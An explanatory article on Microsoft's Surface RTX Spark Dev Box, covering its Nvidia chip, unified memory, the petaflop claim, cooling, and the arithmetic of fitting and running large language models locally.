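# Microsoft Surface RTX Spark Dev Box: a desktop PC for running AI models and agents locally

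## What is the Surface RTX Spark Dev Box?

The Surface RTX Spark Dev Box is Microsoft's small desktop computer for software developers who want to run artificial intelligence models locally instead of on rented servers. It runs Windows 11 Pro on RTX Spark, an Nvidia chip package that combines an Arm processor and a graphics processor, which share 128 GB of memory. The buyer supplies the monitor and keyboard. Microsoft announced the machine on 2 June 2026 at Build, its annual developer conference, and opened pre-orders on 7 October at $5,999.99. Surface is Microsoft's computer brand, best known for tablets and laptops. Bowden (2026), in *Microsoft is making a Surface mini PC for AI developers*, described the Dev Box as the first Surface mini PC.

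Microsoft's *Building the next generation of devices for developers* (2026) presents the machine mainly as a way to save money. Developers who build on AI usually send each request to a model in a data centre and pay according to how much text they send and receive. They pay the same rate for failed experiments as for finished work. Microsoft argues that much of this work does not need the best model available, so developers could do it on a machine they already own and use paid models in the data centre for the hard problems. Its second argument is privacy, since a company can keep more of its models and data on its own hardware.

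Microsoft claims that the Dev Box delivers up to 1 petaflop of AI computing, or a thousand trillion arithmetic operations per second. The figure is a theoretical peak from Nvidia, according to Microsoft's footnote. Microsoft also claims that the machine can run models of more than 120 billion parameters, with a context of 1 million tokens, "at interactive speeds", but doesn't specify a speed. It says the machine can also fine-tune models that used to require rented cloud hardware. The aluminium case doubles as a heatsink, which Microsoft says helps with jobs that run for hours.

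### The terms in Microsoft's description

Running a trained language model is called inference, and it consists of a long series of calculations. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are often words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. It then combines those numbers with the model's parameters, the values learned in training, through many layers of multiplication and addition. The result is a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the following token.

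A "120B" model has 120 billion parameters, and normally all of them have to be in memory while it runs, which is why Microsoft's advertising emphasizes the 128 GB of memory. The context is the text the model can take into account at once, including what it has already written. A million tokens is very roughly 750,000 English words, or several long novels.

Training comes before inference, sets the parameters, and takes far more computation. The model predicts the next token in existing text, and the training software measures the error and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. The software repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. Nobody trains a leading model from scratch on a desktop. Fine-tuning is a smaller job in which a developer continues training an existing model on a small collection of new examples, such as a company's own code or its answers to customers, until the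 model learns the style or the task. It still needs more memory than inference because the computer has to hold the corrections as well as the parameters. Many developers therefore freeze the original parameters and train only a small set of added ones.

All of this requires the files that contain a model's parameters, also known as weights. The makers of open-weight models publish those files for anyone to download. Anthropic's Claude and most other leading commercial models are closed, so customers send text to a server and never receive the weights. A Dev Box can call a closed model over the internet but cannot run one itself, however much memory it has. Its usefulness therefore depends on which models its owner can obtain. Besides open-weight models, Microsoft offers some for local use, including Aion 1.0 Instruct, according to its product page, *Introducing Surface RTX Spark Dev Box*.

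Microsoft also advertises the machine for running agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps by using tools, files and programs. Usually, a controlling program gives the model a goal and a list of tools it may use. The model outputs a request, such as to open a file or run a test, and the program carries it out, adds the result to the context and runs the model again. A single instruction from a person can set off dozens or hundreds of these rounds of inference, each of which has to take account of everything that came before. On a cloud service every round adds to the bill, while on a desktop it only takes more electricity and time. This kind of hardware therefore suits someone who runs agents better than someone who asks a chatbot a few questions a day.

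A graphics processor, or GPU, performs large numbers of simple operations at once, which suits both drawing images and the multiplications inside an AI model. CUDA is Nvidia's platform for programming its GPUs for general calculation. Researchers and companies have built AI software on CUDA for well over a decade, and that software will not run on a GPU from AMD, Apple or Qualcomm unless someone adapts it. A developer who finds a new model or training tool online can usually assume its creators tried it on Nvidia hardware first.

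Arm and x86 are two families of instruction set, the list of basic commands that a main processor can carry out. Intel and AMD make x86 processors, which have run nearly all Windows PCs for decades. Phones, Apple's current Macs and RTX Spark use Arm processors. The two instruction sets are incompatible, so a program built for x86 does not run directly on Arm. Its developer can build a second version for Arm, or Windows can translate the x86 instructions while the program runs. This translation, called emulation, slows the program. It also does not work for all software. Microsoft warns owners of an earlier Arm machine that drivers, the small programs that operate hardware, may work only if they are designed for Arm-based Windows PCs.

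CUDA does not remove this difficulty. The part of an AI program that runs on the GPU does not depend on whether the main processor is Arm or x86, but the developer still has to provide an Arm version of the rest or accept emulation.

### Announcement, pre-orders and delivery

The Dev Box was the second Surface computer with Nvidia's RTX Spark chip. On 31 May 2026, two days before Build, Microsoft (2026) had introduced Surface Laptop Ultra, a laptop with the same chip and up to 128 GB of memory. According to Thurrott's *Microsoft Announces Surface Laptop Ultra With Nvidia RTX Spark Chip*, Nvidia intended the chip for premium Arm-based laptops and mini PCs, with the first due in the autumn. Microsoft announced the Dev Box on 2 June but gave no price and no date more specific than "later this year". It planned to sell the machine only in the United States and only through Microsoft.com. Microsoft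 noted in a footnote that both computers were pre-release products and that their sale and delivery depended on regulatory approval.

Microsoft announced the Dev Box's price on 7 October at an event in San Francisco, where its chief executive and Nvidia's both appeared. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft and Nvidia launch Surface Laptop Ultra with RTX Spark* reported that pre-orders for the Dev Box and the Surface Laptop Ultra opened that day and that devices would ship on 16 October. That date is probably wrong for the Dev Box. Wilson (2026), in *Microsoft announces Surface Laptop Ultra with Nvidia RTX Spark*, gave 16 October for the laptop and November for the Dev Box, and Campbell (2026), in *Microsoft's Surface RTX Spark Dev Box costs an eye-watering $6,000*, also reported November.

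It is not clear whether Microsoft kept to that. A copy of the product page dated 16 November still had a "Pre-order" button next to the price, which suggests that general sale had not begun by then. The first machines could have shipped in the following two weeks, but as of early December there appear to be no reports of buyers receiving one, no reviews and no notice of a delay.

### Earlier Arm machines for developers

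Windows on Arm has long had a circular problem. People are reluctant to buy an Arm PC if their programs run slowly in emulation, and developers are reluctant to make Arm versions for PCs that few people own. One way to address this is to sell developers a small Arm desktop for building and testing their software. Companies tried this more than once before the Dev Box, without lasting success. Microsoft no longer sells its Windows Dev Kit 2023, and Qualcomm, which makes Snapdragon processors, cancelled the Snapdragon Dev Kit it announced in 2024.

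Microsoft's Windows Dev Kit 2023, also known as Project Volterra, went on sale in October 2022 for $599. Microsoft built it so that developers could write, debug and test native Windows apps for Arm. It had a Snapdragon 8cx Gen 3 processor, 32 GB of memory and 512 GB of storage. It also had a neural processing unit, a small processor for AI calculations that was much less powerful than a large GPU.

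The developer and hardware reviewer Jeff Geerling bought one in its first weeks on sale and took it apart. Geerling (2022) found it quiet, decent for Arm development and good value for the amount of memory, but far slower than Apple's M1 Mac mini, which was already two years old and cost $100 more. His biggest complaint was emulation. He reported that x86 code could run faster through Rosetta 2, Apple's translation software, inside a Linux virtual machine than through Windows' own emulation. He ended the review hoping that Qualcomm would improve or that Microsoft would invest in another chipmaker.

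Qualcomm tried next, announcing the Snapdragon Dev Kit at Build in 2024 for about $900, with the more powerful Snapdragon X Elite chip. The kit was meant to help developers prepare software for laptops with Snapdragon X chips, and it was due in June, the month the first of those laptops went on sale. In *Qualcomm Snapdragon Dev Kit for Windows Teardown (2024)*, Geerling (2024) describes ordering one in July, when the distributor's website promised next-day shipping, and receiving it in late September, three months after the laptops went on sale.

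Qualcomm had announced the kit with an HDMI port for a monitor, but Geerling found that the port was missing, although its circuitry, including the converter chip, was inside the case. According to a notice on the case, the kit was for evaluation only and lacked approval for resale from the FCC, the American regulator of electronic equipment. The kit came with Windows 11 Home, a strange choice for professional developers.

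On 17 October 2024 Qualcomm cancelled the Snapdragon Dev Kit. The company wrote that the kit "comprehensively has not met our usual standards of excellence", in an email reproduced in Geerling's *Qualcomm cancels Snapdragon Dev Kit, refunds all orders*. It ended support, cancelled outstanding orders, authorised refunds and let customers keep any units they had received. Windows Central's *A huge disaster* (2024) reported that one small batch had shipped.

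This is the gap that reporters had in mind when Microsoft announced the Dev Box. TechSpot's *Microsoft Surface RTX Spark Dev Box packs 128GB unified memory* (2026) placed the new machine in the space that Qualcomm had meant to occupy, and Gadget Review's *Microsoft’s Surface RTX Spark Dev Box Fills Qualcomm’s Windows Arm Void* made the same point in its headline. (TechSpot went slightly too far in writing that the Qualcomm kit never reached the market, since Geerling and a few others did get theirs.)

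Like the Windows Dev Kit 2023 and the Snapdragon Dev Kit, the Dev Box is a compact Arm desktop for Windows developers, but it carries Microsoft's own consumer brand and uses a different chipmaker, much as Geerling had wished. Its purpose is less similar. The earlier kits were cheap tools for getting software onto Arm. The Dev Box costs nearly seven times as much as Qualcomm's kit and ten times as much as the Windows Dev Kit, and Bowden took it to be for all developers, whether or not they care about Windows on Arm. Its main attractions are the Nvidia GPU, CUDA and the large memory, and the Arm processor is incidental. A developer who only wants to check that a program runs on Arm would do better with an ordinary Arm laptop.

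## What is inside it, and is it passively cooled?

RTX Spark consists of two chiplets, separate pieces of silicon side by side in one package. One is an Nvidia graphics processor that uses Blackwell, the design in GeForce RTX 50 graphics cards. MediaTek, a Taiwanese company best known for phone chips, designed the other, which holds the Arm processor and the input and output circuits, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Officially Enters PC Market* (2026). Timm's *RTX Spark (N1X) im Test* describes the package as the first Nvidia chip that can run Windows laptops and mini PCs without an AMD or Intel processor, though Microsoft's first Surface tablet also had an Nvidia Arm chip in 2012. That tablet ran Windows RT, a restricted version that could not run ordinary desktop programs.

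Wccftech describes the chip as a development of GB10, the chip in DGX Spark, a small Linux desktop that Nvidia has sold to AI developers since October 2025. DGX Spark is therefore a useful guide to details that Microsoft leaves out, although Nvidia may have changed the clock or memory speeds for the Windows version.

### The processor and the graphics processor

Microsoft's *Introducing a powerful new chapter for Windows PCs* (2026) gives the chip's maximum as 20 Arm cores, 6,144 Blackwell graphics cores and 128 GB of memory. Laptops may have fewer cores, because the N1X comes with 18 or 20 processor cores and 5,120 or 6,144 graphics cores, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's RTX Spark N1X launches in October for laptops and desktops* reported. Microsoft sells the Dev Box in only one configuration, with the fastest version of the chip and all 128 GB, according to Brecher in *Microsofts Mac Studio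 Konkurrent mit 1.000 Lüftungsöffnungen startet in den Verkauf*.

Ten of the Arm cores are fast Cortex-X925s, and ten are slower Cortex-A725s that use less power. HotHardware gives a top clock speed of 4.1 GHz. Microsoft calls this processor "Grace", but Nvidia first used that name for a 72-core server processor with a different type of Arm core, so it is a poor guide to speed. In AI work, the processor mostly loads files, splits text into tokens and sends work to the graphics processor. When an agent compiles a program or runs a set of tests, however, the Arm cores do most of the work, and a slow processor would leave the graphics processor idle.

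A graphics core, which Nvidia calls a CUDA core, can do one multiplication and one addition per clock tick. At about 2.5 GHz, 6,144 of them can do

6,144 × 2 × 2.5 billion ≈ 31 trillion operations per second

on ordinary 32-bit numbers, which matches the 31 teraflops that Wccftech gives for GB10. (A teraflop is a thousandth of a petaflop.) The advertised petaflop is about 32 times as much. It comes from the tensor cores, separate units in the same graphics processor that multiply whole blocks of low-precision numbers at once.

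HotHardware compares the graphics processor with a GeForce RTX 5070, a mid-range desktop card with the same number of cores. But the card alone can draw 250 W, more than RTX Spark can, and it has much faster memory, though far less of it.

### One pool of memory

In an ordinary desktop with a separate graphics card, the processor and the card each have their own memory. Before the card can run a model, the computer has to copy the model's parameters over a PCIe slot into the card's memory, which is usually small. An RTX 5070 has 12 GB, and even the RTX 5090, Nvidia's top consumer card of the same generation, has only 32 GB.

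A model that is too large for the card can still run, but slowly. The software keeps part of the model in main memory and must either send those parameters through the slot as the card needs them or have the main processor do that part of the calculation. A full-width PCIe 5 slot, the current fast type, carries about 64 GB per second in each direction. Sending 30 GB through it takes nearly half a second, and the software may have to repeat this for every token.

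RTX Spark avoids this because both processors use the same 128 GB of memory. According to Android Authority, they share a single address space, so a memory address refers to the same data for either processor. The memory is also coherent, so if the Arm processor changes a number, the graphics processor gets the new value without any program having to copy it. A developer can load a large model once, and both processors can work on it without moving it.

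The graphics processor shares the memory with Windows and the developer's programs. Mujtaba (2026), in *Microsoft's Brings The "NVIDIA Power" To Devs*, reports that it can use up to 112 GB. That is three and a half times the memory of an RTX 5090.

Unified memory has drawbacks. The Dev Box uses LPDDR5X, a compact, low-power memory common in phones and thin laptops, which moves data more slowly than the memory on a graphics card. Both processors share its bandwidth, so a program that processes a lot of data on the Arm cores can slow a model down. Manufacturers normally solder LPDDR5X to the circuit board, so an owner who later needs more than 128 GB will probably need another computer.

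### How fast is the memory?

When a model writes text for one user, the graphics processor has to reread the parameters it uses from memory for each token. It often finishes the arithmetic before the next parameters arrive. Memory bandwidth therefore tends to limit writing speed more than the petaflop of computing power does, but Microsoft's announcement doesn't include a bandwidth figure.

The closest official number is for DGX Spark. NVIDIA lists its memory bandwidth as 273 GB/s, over a connection 256 bits wide. A connection of that width moves 32 bytes at a time, so 273 GB/s corresponds to about 8.5 billion transfers per second:

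32 bytes × 8.53 billion ≈ 273 GB/s.

Wccftech reports that GB10 supports memory with up to 9.4 billion transfers per second, which would give 301 GB/s. If the Dev Box has the same memory connection, its bandwidth should be between about 270 and 300 GB/s, depending on the memory chips Microsoft chose. The RTX 5070 has a memory bandwidth of 672 GB/s and the RTX 5090 has 1,792 GB/s. A model that fits on one of those cards will usually generate text faster there, but an 80 GB model fits on neither.

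Some coverage, including Wccftech's, gives RTX Spark's memory twice this bandwidth, at 600 GB/s. That figure is almost certainly the bandwidth of NVLink-C2C, the connection between the two chiplets. HotHardware and Android Authority both use it that way, and Android Authority adds that it is bidirectional. Each direction would then have about 300 GB/s, close to what the memory can deliver. Users in *Spark CPU*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, came to the same conclusion when they asked whether the new chip had faster memory than DGX Spark.

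The connection is still fast for its purpose, with five times the bandwidth of PCIe 5 according to NVIDIA (2025). A full-width PCIe 5 slot carries about 128 GB/s counting both directions, and five times that is 640 GB/s, which roughly agrees with the 600 GB/s in press reports. The connection lets the graphics processor use memory on the other side of the package at close to full speed, but it cannot make the memory itself faster.

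### What does "1 petaflop" mean?

Microsoft qualifies its petaflop claim in a footnote: "Based on 1 Theoretical FP4 TOPS using the sparsity feature." TOPS means trillions of operations per second, so the figure in the footnote is literally a thousandth of a petaflop. The "1" is probably a copying error. NVIDIA's *DGX Spark datasheet* (2025) has almost the same sentence as its footnote 1, and Microsoft seems to have copied the footnote number along with the words. Microsoft evidently means that the peak applies to 4-bit numbers and assumes sparsity.

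FP4 stores a number in 4 bits, which have only 16 possible patterns. The standard version of the format can represent 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each with a plus or minus sign. Parameters are usually small fractions, so they need to be scaled to fit these values. Nvidia's version, NVFP4, divides the parameters into groups of 16 and stores a scale factor for each group. If the factor is 0.002, the software stores a parameter of 0.012 as 6 and recovers it exactly by multiplying 6 by 0.002. A parameter of 0.005 would need the value 2.5, which FP4 doesn't have, so the software rounds it to 2 or 3 and gets back 0.004 or 0.006.

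Models can tolerate many such errors because each result depends on thousands of parameters and the errors partly cancel, though some models lose accuracy. In return, a 4-bit parameter takes a quarter of the memory of a 16-bit one, and the multiplication needs much simpler circuits.

Sparsity means that many of the parameters are zero. Multiplying by zero gives zero, so the chip can skip those calculations. Nvidia's tensor cores can do this when half of the values in each small group are zero, and they then finish in about half the time. Nvidia counts the skipped multiplications as though the chip had done them, which doubles the advertised speed.

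Few users will get that doubling, because it requires a model with half of its parameters set to zero in a specific pattern, and most open-weight models do not come in this form. Converting a model usually also requires further training to recover lost accuracy. An ordinary, or "dense", model gets at most half of the advertised figure, or 500 teraflops at 4 bits.

Many jobs also need more than 4 bits of precision. The maximum speed of Nvidia's tensor cores roughly halves each time the number of bits doubles. Applying that rule to the advertised petaflop gives these estimates.

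| Number format | With sparsity | Without sparsity |
|---|---:|---:|
| 4-bit | 1,000 teraflops | 500 teraflops |
| 8-bit | 500 teraflops | 250 teraflops |
| 16-bit | 250 teraflops | 125 teraflops |

Developers often fine-tune models with 16-bit arithmetic, for which the table gives an eighth of the headline figure. Training software usually multiplies 16-bit numbers but adds up the results in 32 bits to avoid rounding errors, and Nvidia's GeForce cards run at half speed in that mode. If RTX Spark has the same restriction, its maximum for this work would be about 62 teraflops.

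All of these are upper limits, reachable only if every tensor core has work on every clock tick. In practice, the cores must wait for memory, and the software runs other operations between multiplications.

Nvidia uses the same method for its other recent products, so the petaflop figure is reasonable for comparing them with each other. It advertises the RTX 5070 at 988 trillion AI operations per second, almost the same as RTX Spark, as expected since both have the same number of cores. Comparisons with Apple or AMD machines are harder because a buyer first has to check which number format the other company used and whether it assumed sparsity.

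### Ports, storage and networking

Microsoft lists two USB-C ports, one USB-A port, HDMI, Ethernet and a headphone jack. Brecher reports two USB-A ports, but Mujtaba and Freedman (in *Microsoft debuts Surface RTX Spark Dev Box*) both list one. Brecher also reports a 2 TB solid-state drive. A Microsoft footnote about the 6 GHz band implies that the machine supports a recent version of Wi-Fi, since older versions don't use that band.

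DGX Spark has better connectivity. NVIDIA lists four USB-C ports, 10-gigabit Ethernet and a ConnectX-7 network adapter, a type used in data centres. Owners can use the adapter to connect two DGX Sparks and split a model that is too large for one. Microsoft's list for the Dev Box includes no equivalent adapter and does not give the Ethernet port's speed. Two Dev Boxes could still work together over an ordinary network, but far more slowly.

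### The 100 W thermal envelope

Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. The Dev Box has a thermal envelope of 100 W, which means Microsoft designed it to remove 100 joules of heat per second continuously. If a chip produces heat faster than the computer can remove it, the chip gets hotter until the system lowers its clock speed to protect it, which is called throttling.

TechSpot gives 45 to 80 W as the typical range for RTX Spark laptops, and Freedman wrote that 100 W is more than a laptop can offer. But Sohail (2026), in *RTX Spark To Encourage Industry Towards Lighter Laptops*, gives a target of 110 W for Microsoft's Surface Laptop Ultra. The figures may measure different things, since manufacturers sometimes include other components or allow a higher limit for short periods. If the laptop can sustain 110 W, the Dev Box has no power advantage over it.

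Giving a chip more power raises its speed by a smaller percentage than its wattage. Power use is proportional to clock speed and to the square of voltage, and a higher clock speed usually requires a higher voltage, so near the top of a chip's range, power grows roughly with the cube of speed. By that rule, a chip with 100 W would run about 8% faster than the same chip with 80 W, and about 30% faster than one with 45 W. Wccftech gives 140 W for GB10, which would make the Dev Box about 11% slower than a machine that gives the chip its full power. These are rough estimates for work limited by the speed of arithmetic, and more power helps less when the chip is waiting for data from memory.

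A computer with poor cooling can run at full speed for a few minutes, and so do well in a short benchmark, because its metal absorbs heat. A kilogram of aluminium takes about 900 joules to warm by 1 °C, so if it absorbed 100 W and lost none, it would take about four and a half minutes to warm by 30 °C. Over ten hours of fine-tuning, this storage makes little difference, and the computer can only produce heat as fast as it sheds it. Microsoft promises that the Dev Box will keep its performance "consistent through long training runs", and checking that would take a test of at least half an hour or so.

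### Is it passively cooled?

A passively cooled computer has no fan. Its heat spreads through metal, then escapes by radiation and by warming the surrounding air, which rises. Mujtaba, who writes for the hardware site Wccftech, wrote that the Dev Box is "fully passive-cooled" and "runs at zero noise", but the article names no source for this. Mujtaba may have inferred it from the 100 W figure and the aluminium case, which the article mentions just before. Trend Hunter's *Surface RTX Spark Dev Box Packs 128gb Unified Memory* also calls the case a "passive heatsink".

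Microsoft itself claims only that the case doubles as a heatsink and, on its product page, that it has 1,000 air vents. A heatsink is a piece of metal that spreads heat over a larger surface. Most heatsinks in desktop computers have a fan blowing on them, so the case could be a heatsink with or without a fan inside. Microsoft's marketing text never calls the machine passive, fanless or silent. This is mild evidence for a fan, because complete silence would be a strong selling point for an expensive computer that sits on a desk and runs all night.

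The vents don't show whether the machine has a fan either, since both a fan and natural convection need openings for air. Freedman and TechSpot each compared the perforated top to that of the Xbox Series X, Microsoft's games console, which has a large fan directly under its grille. The number 1,000 refers to the 1,000 teraflops. A reader who counted the openings in a picture below Freedman's article found 836, each with four smaller holes. Bell (2026), in *Here's what the $6,000 Surface RTX Spark Dev Box looks like*, compared the machine to an oversized Lego brick, which gives a fair idea of its shape.

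Physics gives a better indication. The heat that a surface sheds is approximately

heat = h × area × temperature difference,

where h measures how easily heat leaves the surface. For metal in still air, 10 W per square metre per degree is a reasonable value that includes both convection and radiation. Suppose the case may become 30 °C hotter than the room, or about 52 °C in a room at 22 °C, which is already unpleasant to hold. To shed 100 W it needs

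100 ÷ (10 × 30) ≈ 0.33 square metres

of surface. A plain cube with that much surface would measure about 24 cm on each side. A flat box 5 cm high would have to be about 36 cm square.

Neither Microsoft's announcement nor the reports by Mujtaba, Freedman and Brecher give the machine's dimensions. Microsoft calls the Dev Box compact, so Nvidia's DGX Spark, another compact machine, can serve as a comparison. Nvidia's datasheet lists DGX Spark at 150 × 150 × 50.5 mm, which gives it an outer surface of about 0.075 square metres. A smooth box of that size would shed about 23 W in still air if it were 30 °C hotter than the room. It would have to be 133 °C hotter than the room to shed 100 W. Nvidia uses fans to cool DGX Spark.

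The best argument for Mujtaba's version is that the walls of the vents give the case more surface area than a smooth box. A box the size of DGX Spark would need about 0.26 square metres of extra surface, or 2.6 square centimetres for each of 1,000 vents. Square vents 4 mm wide would provide this if they were about 16 mm deep. They would take up around 70% of the top, which is possible. Mujtaba and Trend Hunter both report that Microsoft 3D-prints the case, and 3D printing can produce internal channels that would be difficult to cut from a solid block.

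But surface inside a narrow vent sheds less heat than surface on the outside. Roughly half of the assumed heat loss is radiation, and the walls of a vent mostly radiate at each other. Without that half, the vents would have to be about 32 mm deep, in a box only 50 mm high that also has to hold a circuit board, a drive and the ports. Warm air also moves slowly through narrow openings without a fan. The real Dev Box may be considerably larger than DGX Spark, which would make passive cooling easier. Microsoft could also let the case get hotter. At 50 °C above room temperature, it would need only 0.2 square metres of surface, but the metal would be too hot to touch safely.

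A fan makes cooling much easier. If the air warms by 15 °C as it passes through the case, about 5.5 litres of air per second can carry away 100 W. A small fan can move that much at low speed without making much noise. Leaving it out would make the machine larger or hotter, which would be an odd choice unless Microsoft wanted the machine to be silent, and it does not advertise silence.

The Dev Box probably has a fan, and the claim that it is fully passive is weak until someone opens one or Microsoft confirms it. No teardown or hands-on report appears to have settled the question by early December. A compact, fanless machine probably couldn't sustain 100 W and stay cool to the touch. If the Dev Box does turn out to be fanless and about as small as DGX Spark, the 100 W figure would be doubtful, because the chip would probably have to slow down after the first few minutes of a long job. Anyone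 who needs a silent computer, such as for a recording studio, would be better off waiting for a noise measurement. A quiet fan would matter little to most developers, and it would make Microsoft's promise of steady performance easier to believe.

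## How large a model can it hold, and how fast could it run one?

Microsoft claims that the Dev Box can run models of more than 120 billion parameters, with a context of 1 million tokens, at interactive speeds. Simple arithmetic is enough to check most of this. The claim is plausible for a few recent models designed to need less data per token. It fails for conventional models of the same size, which would overflow the memory at that context length and generate text more slowly than most people read. Even with a suitable model, the Dev Box would probably take more than ten minutes to process a new million-token prompt before producing the first word of the answer.

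### Do 120 billion parameters fit?

The memory that a model's parameters need, in bytes, is

parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8.

Developers usually train models with 16 bits per parameter. At that precision, a model with 120 billion parameters needs 240 GB, nearly twice the Dev Box's total memory. The table compares this with the memory needed at lower precisions and with the 112 GB that Mujtaba says the graphics processor can use.

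| Bits per parameter | Size of a 120B model | Left over from 112 GB |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 16 | 240 GB | does not fit |
| 8 | 120 GB | does not fit |
| 4.5 | 67.5 GB | 44.5 GB |
| 4 | 60 GB | 52 GB |

The 112 GB figure would leave 16 GB for Windows and everything else. Neither Microsoft nor Nvidia appears to have confirmed it, but it is believable. NVIDIA (2026) allots 90% of the memory, or about 115 GB, to the model software in its instructions for running a 120B model on DGX Spark, which runs Linux. A developer who keeps a browser, an editor and a few containers open on the Dev Box may have less memory to spare for a model.

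So a 120B model fits only after quantization, which means storing the parameters with fewer bits. The simplest method is to round the parameters of a finished model. Better methods use sample text to adjust the rounding, or train the model further so that it works well with rounded numbers. NVFP4 uses an 8-bit scale factor for every 16 parameters, which adds half a bit per parameter, so the 4.5-bit row is more realistic than the 4-bit row.

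Real models are a little larger than this because their makers leave sensitive layers at higher precision. The Dev Box can still hold both gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and Nemotron 3 Super, the 120B Nvidia model that Microsoft mentions on the Dev Box's product page. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists 116.8 billion parameters for the first, most stored at 4.25 bits and the rest apparently at 16, for a total of 65 GB. Android Authority's *NVIDIA's RTX Spark looks like a PC chip* (2026) gives about 80 GB for the same model, but that is probably the memory of the data-centre graphics card that OpenAI designed it to fit. Nemotron 3 Super needs at least 83 GB, according to *Nemotron 3 Super* by LM Studio, which makes a program for running models locally.

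Models lose little accuracy at 4 bits if their makers planned for it. NVIDIA reports that Nemotron 3 Super scores 83.7 on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, at full precision and 83.3 in the 4-bit version. On a hard set of command-line tasks, its score falls from 25.8 to 24.5, and on a few other tests the 4-bit version does slightly better. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that the model's successor keeps a median of 99.6% of its full-precision accuracy across 36 tests. NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Super in 4-bit arithmetic from the start and gave the successor extra training for it, so a model that someone else quantizes after release could lose more.

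At 4.5 bits per parameter, 112 GB would hold about 199 billion parameters with no room for anything else, so the practical limit is perhaps 170 to 180 billion. Qwen3-235B, a Chinese open-weight model with 235 billion parameters, is too large at that precision, but a 3-bit format would make it small enough to fit. *Hibana* (Emara, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes software for machines like DGX Spark that stores most parameters at 3.25 bits. At 3.25 bits, 235 billion parameters would take 95 GB. Graphics processors have no circuits for 3-bit multiplication, so the software has to expand the numbers as it uses them. In the paper's tests of science, programming, mathematics and following instructions, the 3-bit version of a smaller Qwen model lost 0.3 to 2.3 points.

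### How much memory does a million tokens need?

The context takes memory as well. Most language models contain attention layers, which let each token draw on the tokens before it. For every token, an attention layer computes a key, a list of numbers that helps later tokens find relevant material, and a value, which contains the material itself. The keys and values of old tokens do not change, so the software stores them instead of computing them again at every step. This store is the KV cache. Its size in bytes is

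2 × layers × KV heads × head size × bytes per number × tokens.

The 2 is for the key and the value. A KV head is one of several sets of keys and values that a layer keeps in parallel, and the head size is how many numbers each key or value contains.

Meta's Llama 3.1 8B is a good example of a conventional model. It has 32 layers, each with 8 KV heads of size 128, as listed in *Memory Inception* (2026). With 16-bit numbers, which take 2 bytes, one token needs

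2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes.

A million tokens would need 131 GB, more than the Dev Box has, for a model whose own parameters take only about 5 or 6 GB at 4 bits. Storing the cache in 8 bits would halve this to 66 GB. The 70B version of Llama 3.1 has 80 layers with the same heads, so its cache would take 328 GB, or 164 GB at 8 bits. (Meta limits both models to 128,000 tokens, so these sums are hypothetical.)

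OpenAI reduced the cache of gpt-oss-120b by limiting half of its 36 layers to the last 128 tokens. The other 18 layers have 8 KV heads of size 64, so they use 36,864 bytes per token at 16 bits. A million tokens would take 37 GB, and the total of 102 GB would just fit. But the model's context ends at 131,072 tokens, so it couldn't meet Microsoft's claim even with more memory.

Nemotron 3 Super can meet it because it is a hybrid. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a model of 88 layers that mostly uses a different design, Mamba-2, in place of attention. A Mamba-2 layer keeps a summary of the text so far and updates it with each token, so its memory does not grow. According to *Nemotron 3*, a page of technical notes on the model family, only 8 of the 88 layers use attention. Another 40 are Mamba-2 layers, and the remaining 40 do not look back at earlier tokens at all. Each attention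 layer has just 2 KV heads of size 128, so with an 8-bit cache a token needs

2 × 8 × 2 × 128 × 1 = 4,096 bytes,

and a million tokens need 4.1 GB. The Mamba-2 summaries add a fixed 0.17 GB. With 83 GB for the model itself, the total is about 87 GB, which leaves 25 GB free.

Nvidia's instructions for DGX Spark support this calculation. They set the context to 1 million tokens with an 8-bit cache and allow up to four conversations at once. Four full conversations would need 17 GB, bringing the total to about 100 GB. The Dev Box could hold that too, if the 112 GB figure is right.

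The model may not use a million tokens well, even if they fit in memory. A fixed-size summary must lose detail, and only the 8 attention layers can look up an exact earlier passage. NVIDIA reports that the 4-bit version scores about 96% on RULER, a test of finding and combining facts in long texts, at both 128,000 and 512,000 tokens, but it lists no result for a million. It reports a score of 81% at a million tokens for the successor's base model. That model's score had fallen to 33.5% after training on shorter texts, and it needed an extra stage of training to recover.

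### Reading the prompt

Inference has two phases with very different speeds. In prefill, the model processes the prompt. All of the prompt's tokens are available from the start, so the graphics processor can read a block of parameters from memory once and apply it to hundreds or thousands of tokens. In decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time, and the processor must read the parameters again for each token.

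The number of tokens in a pass determines which part of the hardware is the bottleneck. A model does about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, per parameter per token. Take a model that uses all its parameters, at 4.5 bits (0.5625 bytes) each, on a machine with 273 GB/s of memory bandwidth and 125 teraflops of 16-bit arithmetic. Reading the parameters takes as long as the arithmetic when

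0.5625 ÷ 273 billion = 2 × tokens ÷ 125 trillion,

or at about 130 tokens. Most prompts are longer, so the speed of arithmetic limits prefill. In decode for one user the pass contains one token, and the arithmetic circuits spend over 99% of their time waiting for memory.

In *Measuring GPU Memory Traffic on the NVIDIA GB10 Without C2C Telemetry*, Panigrahy, Kota and colleagues (2026) observed both phases by running Mistral 7B, a small conventional model, at 16 bits on a machine with the GB10, the chip in the DGX Spark. The machine read a 1,510-token prompt in 0.4 seconds, about 3,800 tokens per second, but wrote only 15.5 tokens per second. During prefill, the chip read the parameters about three times in total because the software split the prompt into chunks. During decode, it read them and the KV cache for every token. The prefill speed implies about 55 teraflops of useful arithmetic,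 a little under half of the 16-bit ceiling.

That rate gives a rough idea of how long Nemotron 3 Super would take to read a million tokens. The model uses about 12 billion of its parameters for each token, so they account for

2 × 12 billion × 1 million = 24 quadrillion operations.

The attention layers need even more, since they compare each token with every earlier one. This takes 4 operations per number in each of the 32 query heads, the parts of a layer that do the comparing:

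4 × 8 layers × 32 heads × 128 × (1 million)² ÷ 2 ≈ 66 quadrillion operations.

The 90 quadrillion operations would take 12 minutes at 125 teraflops and 27 minutes at 55. Lower-precision arithmetic could shorten these times, while the Dev Box's 100 W limit may lengthen them, since NVIDIA lists RTX Spark desktops at 140 W. Either wait would be too long for interactive use. A prompt of 100,000 tokens would take only about a minute, because the computation for attention grows with the square of the prompt's length.

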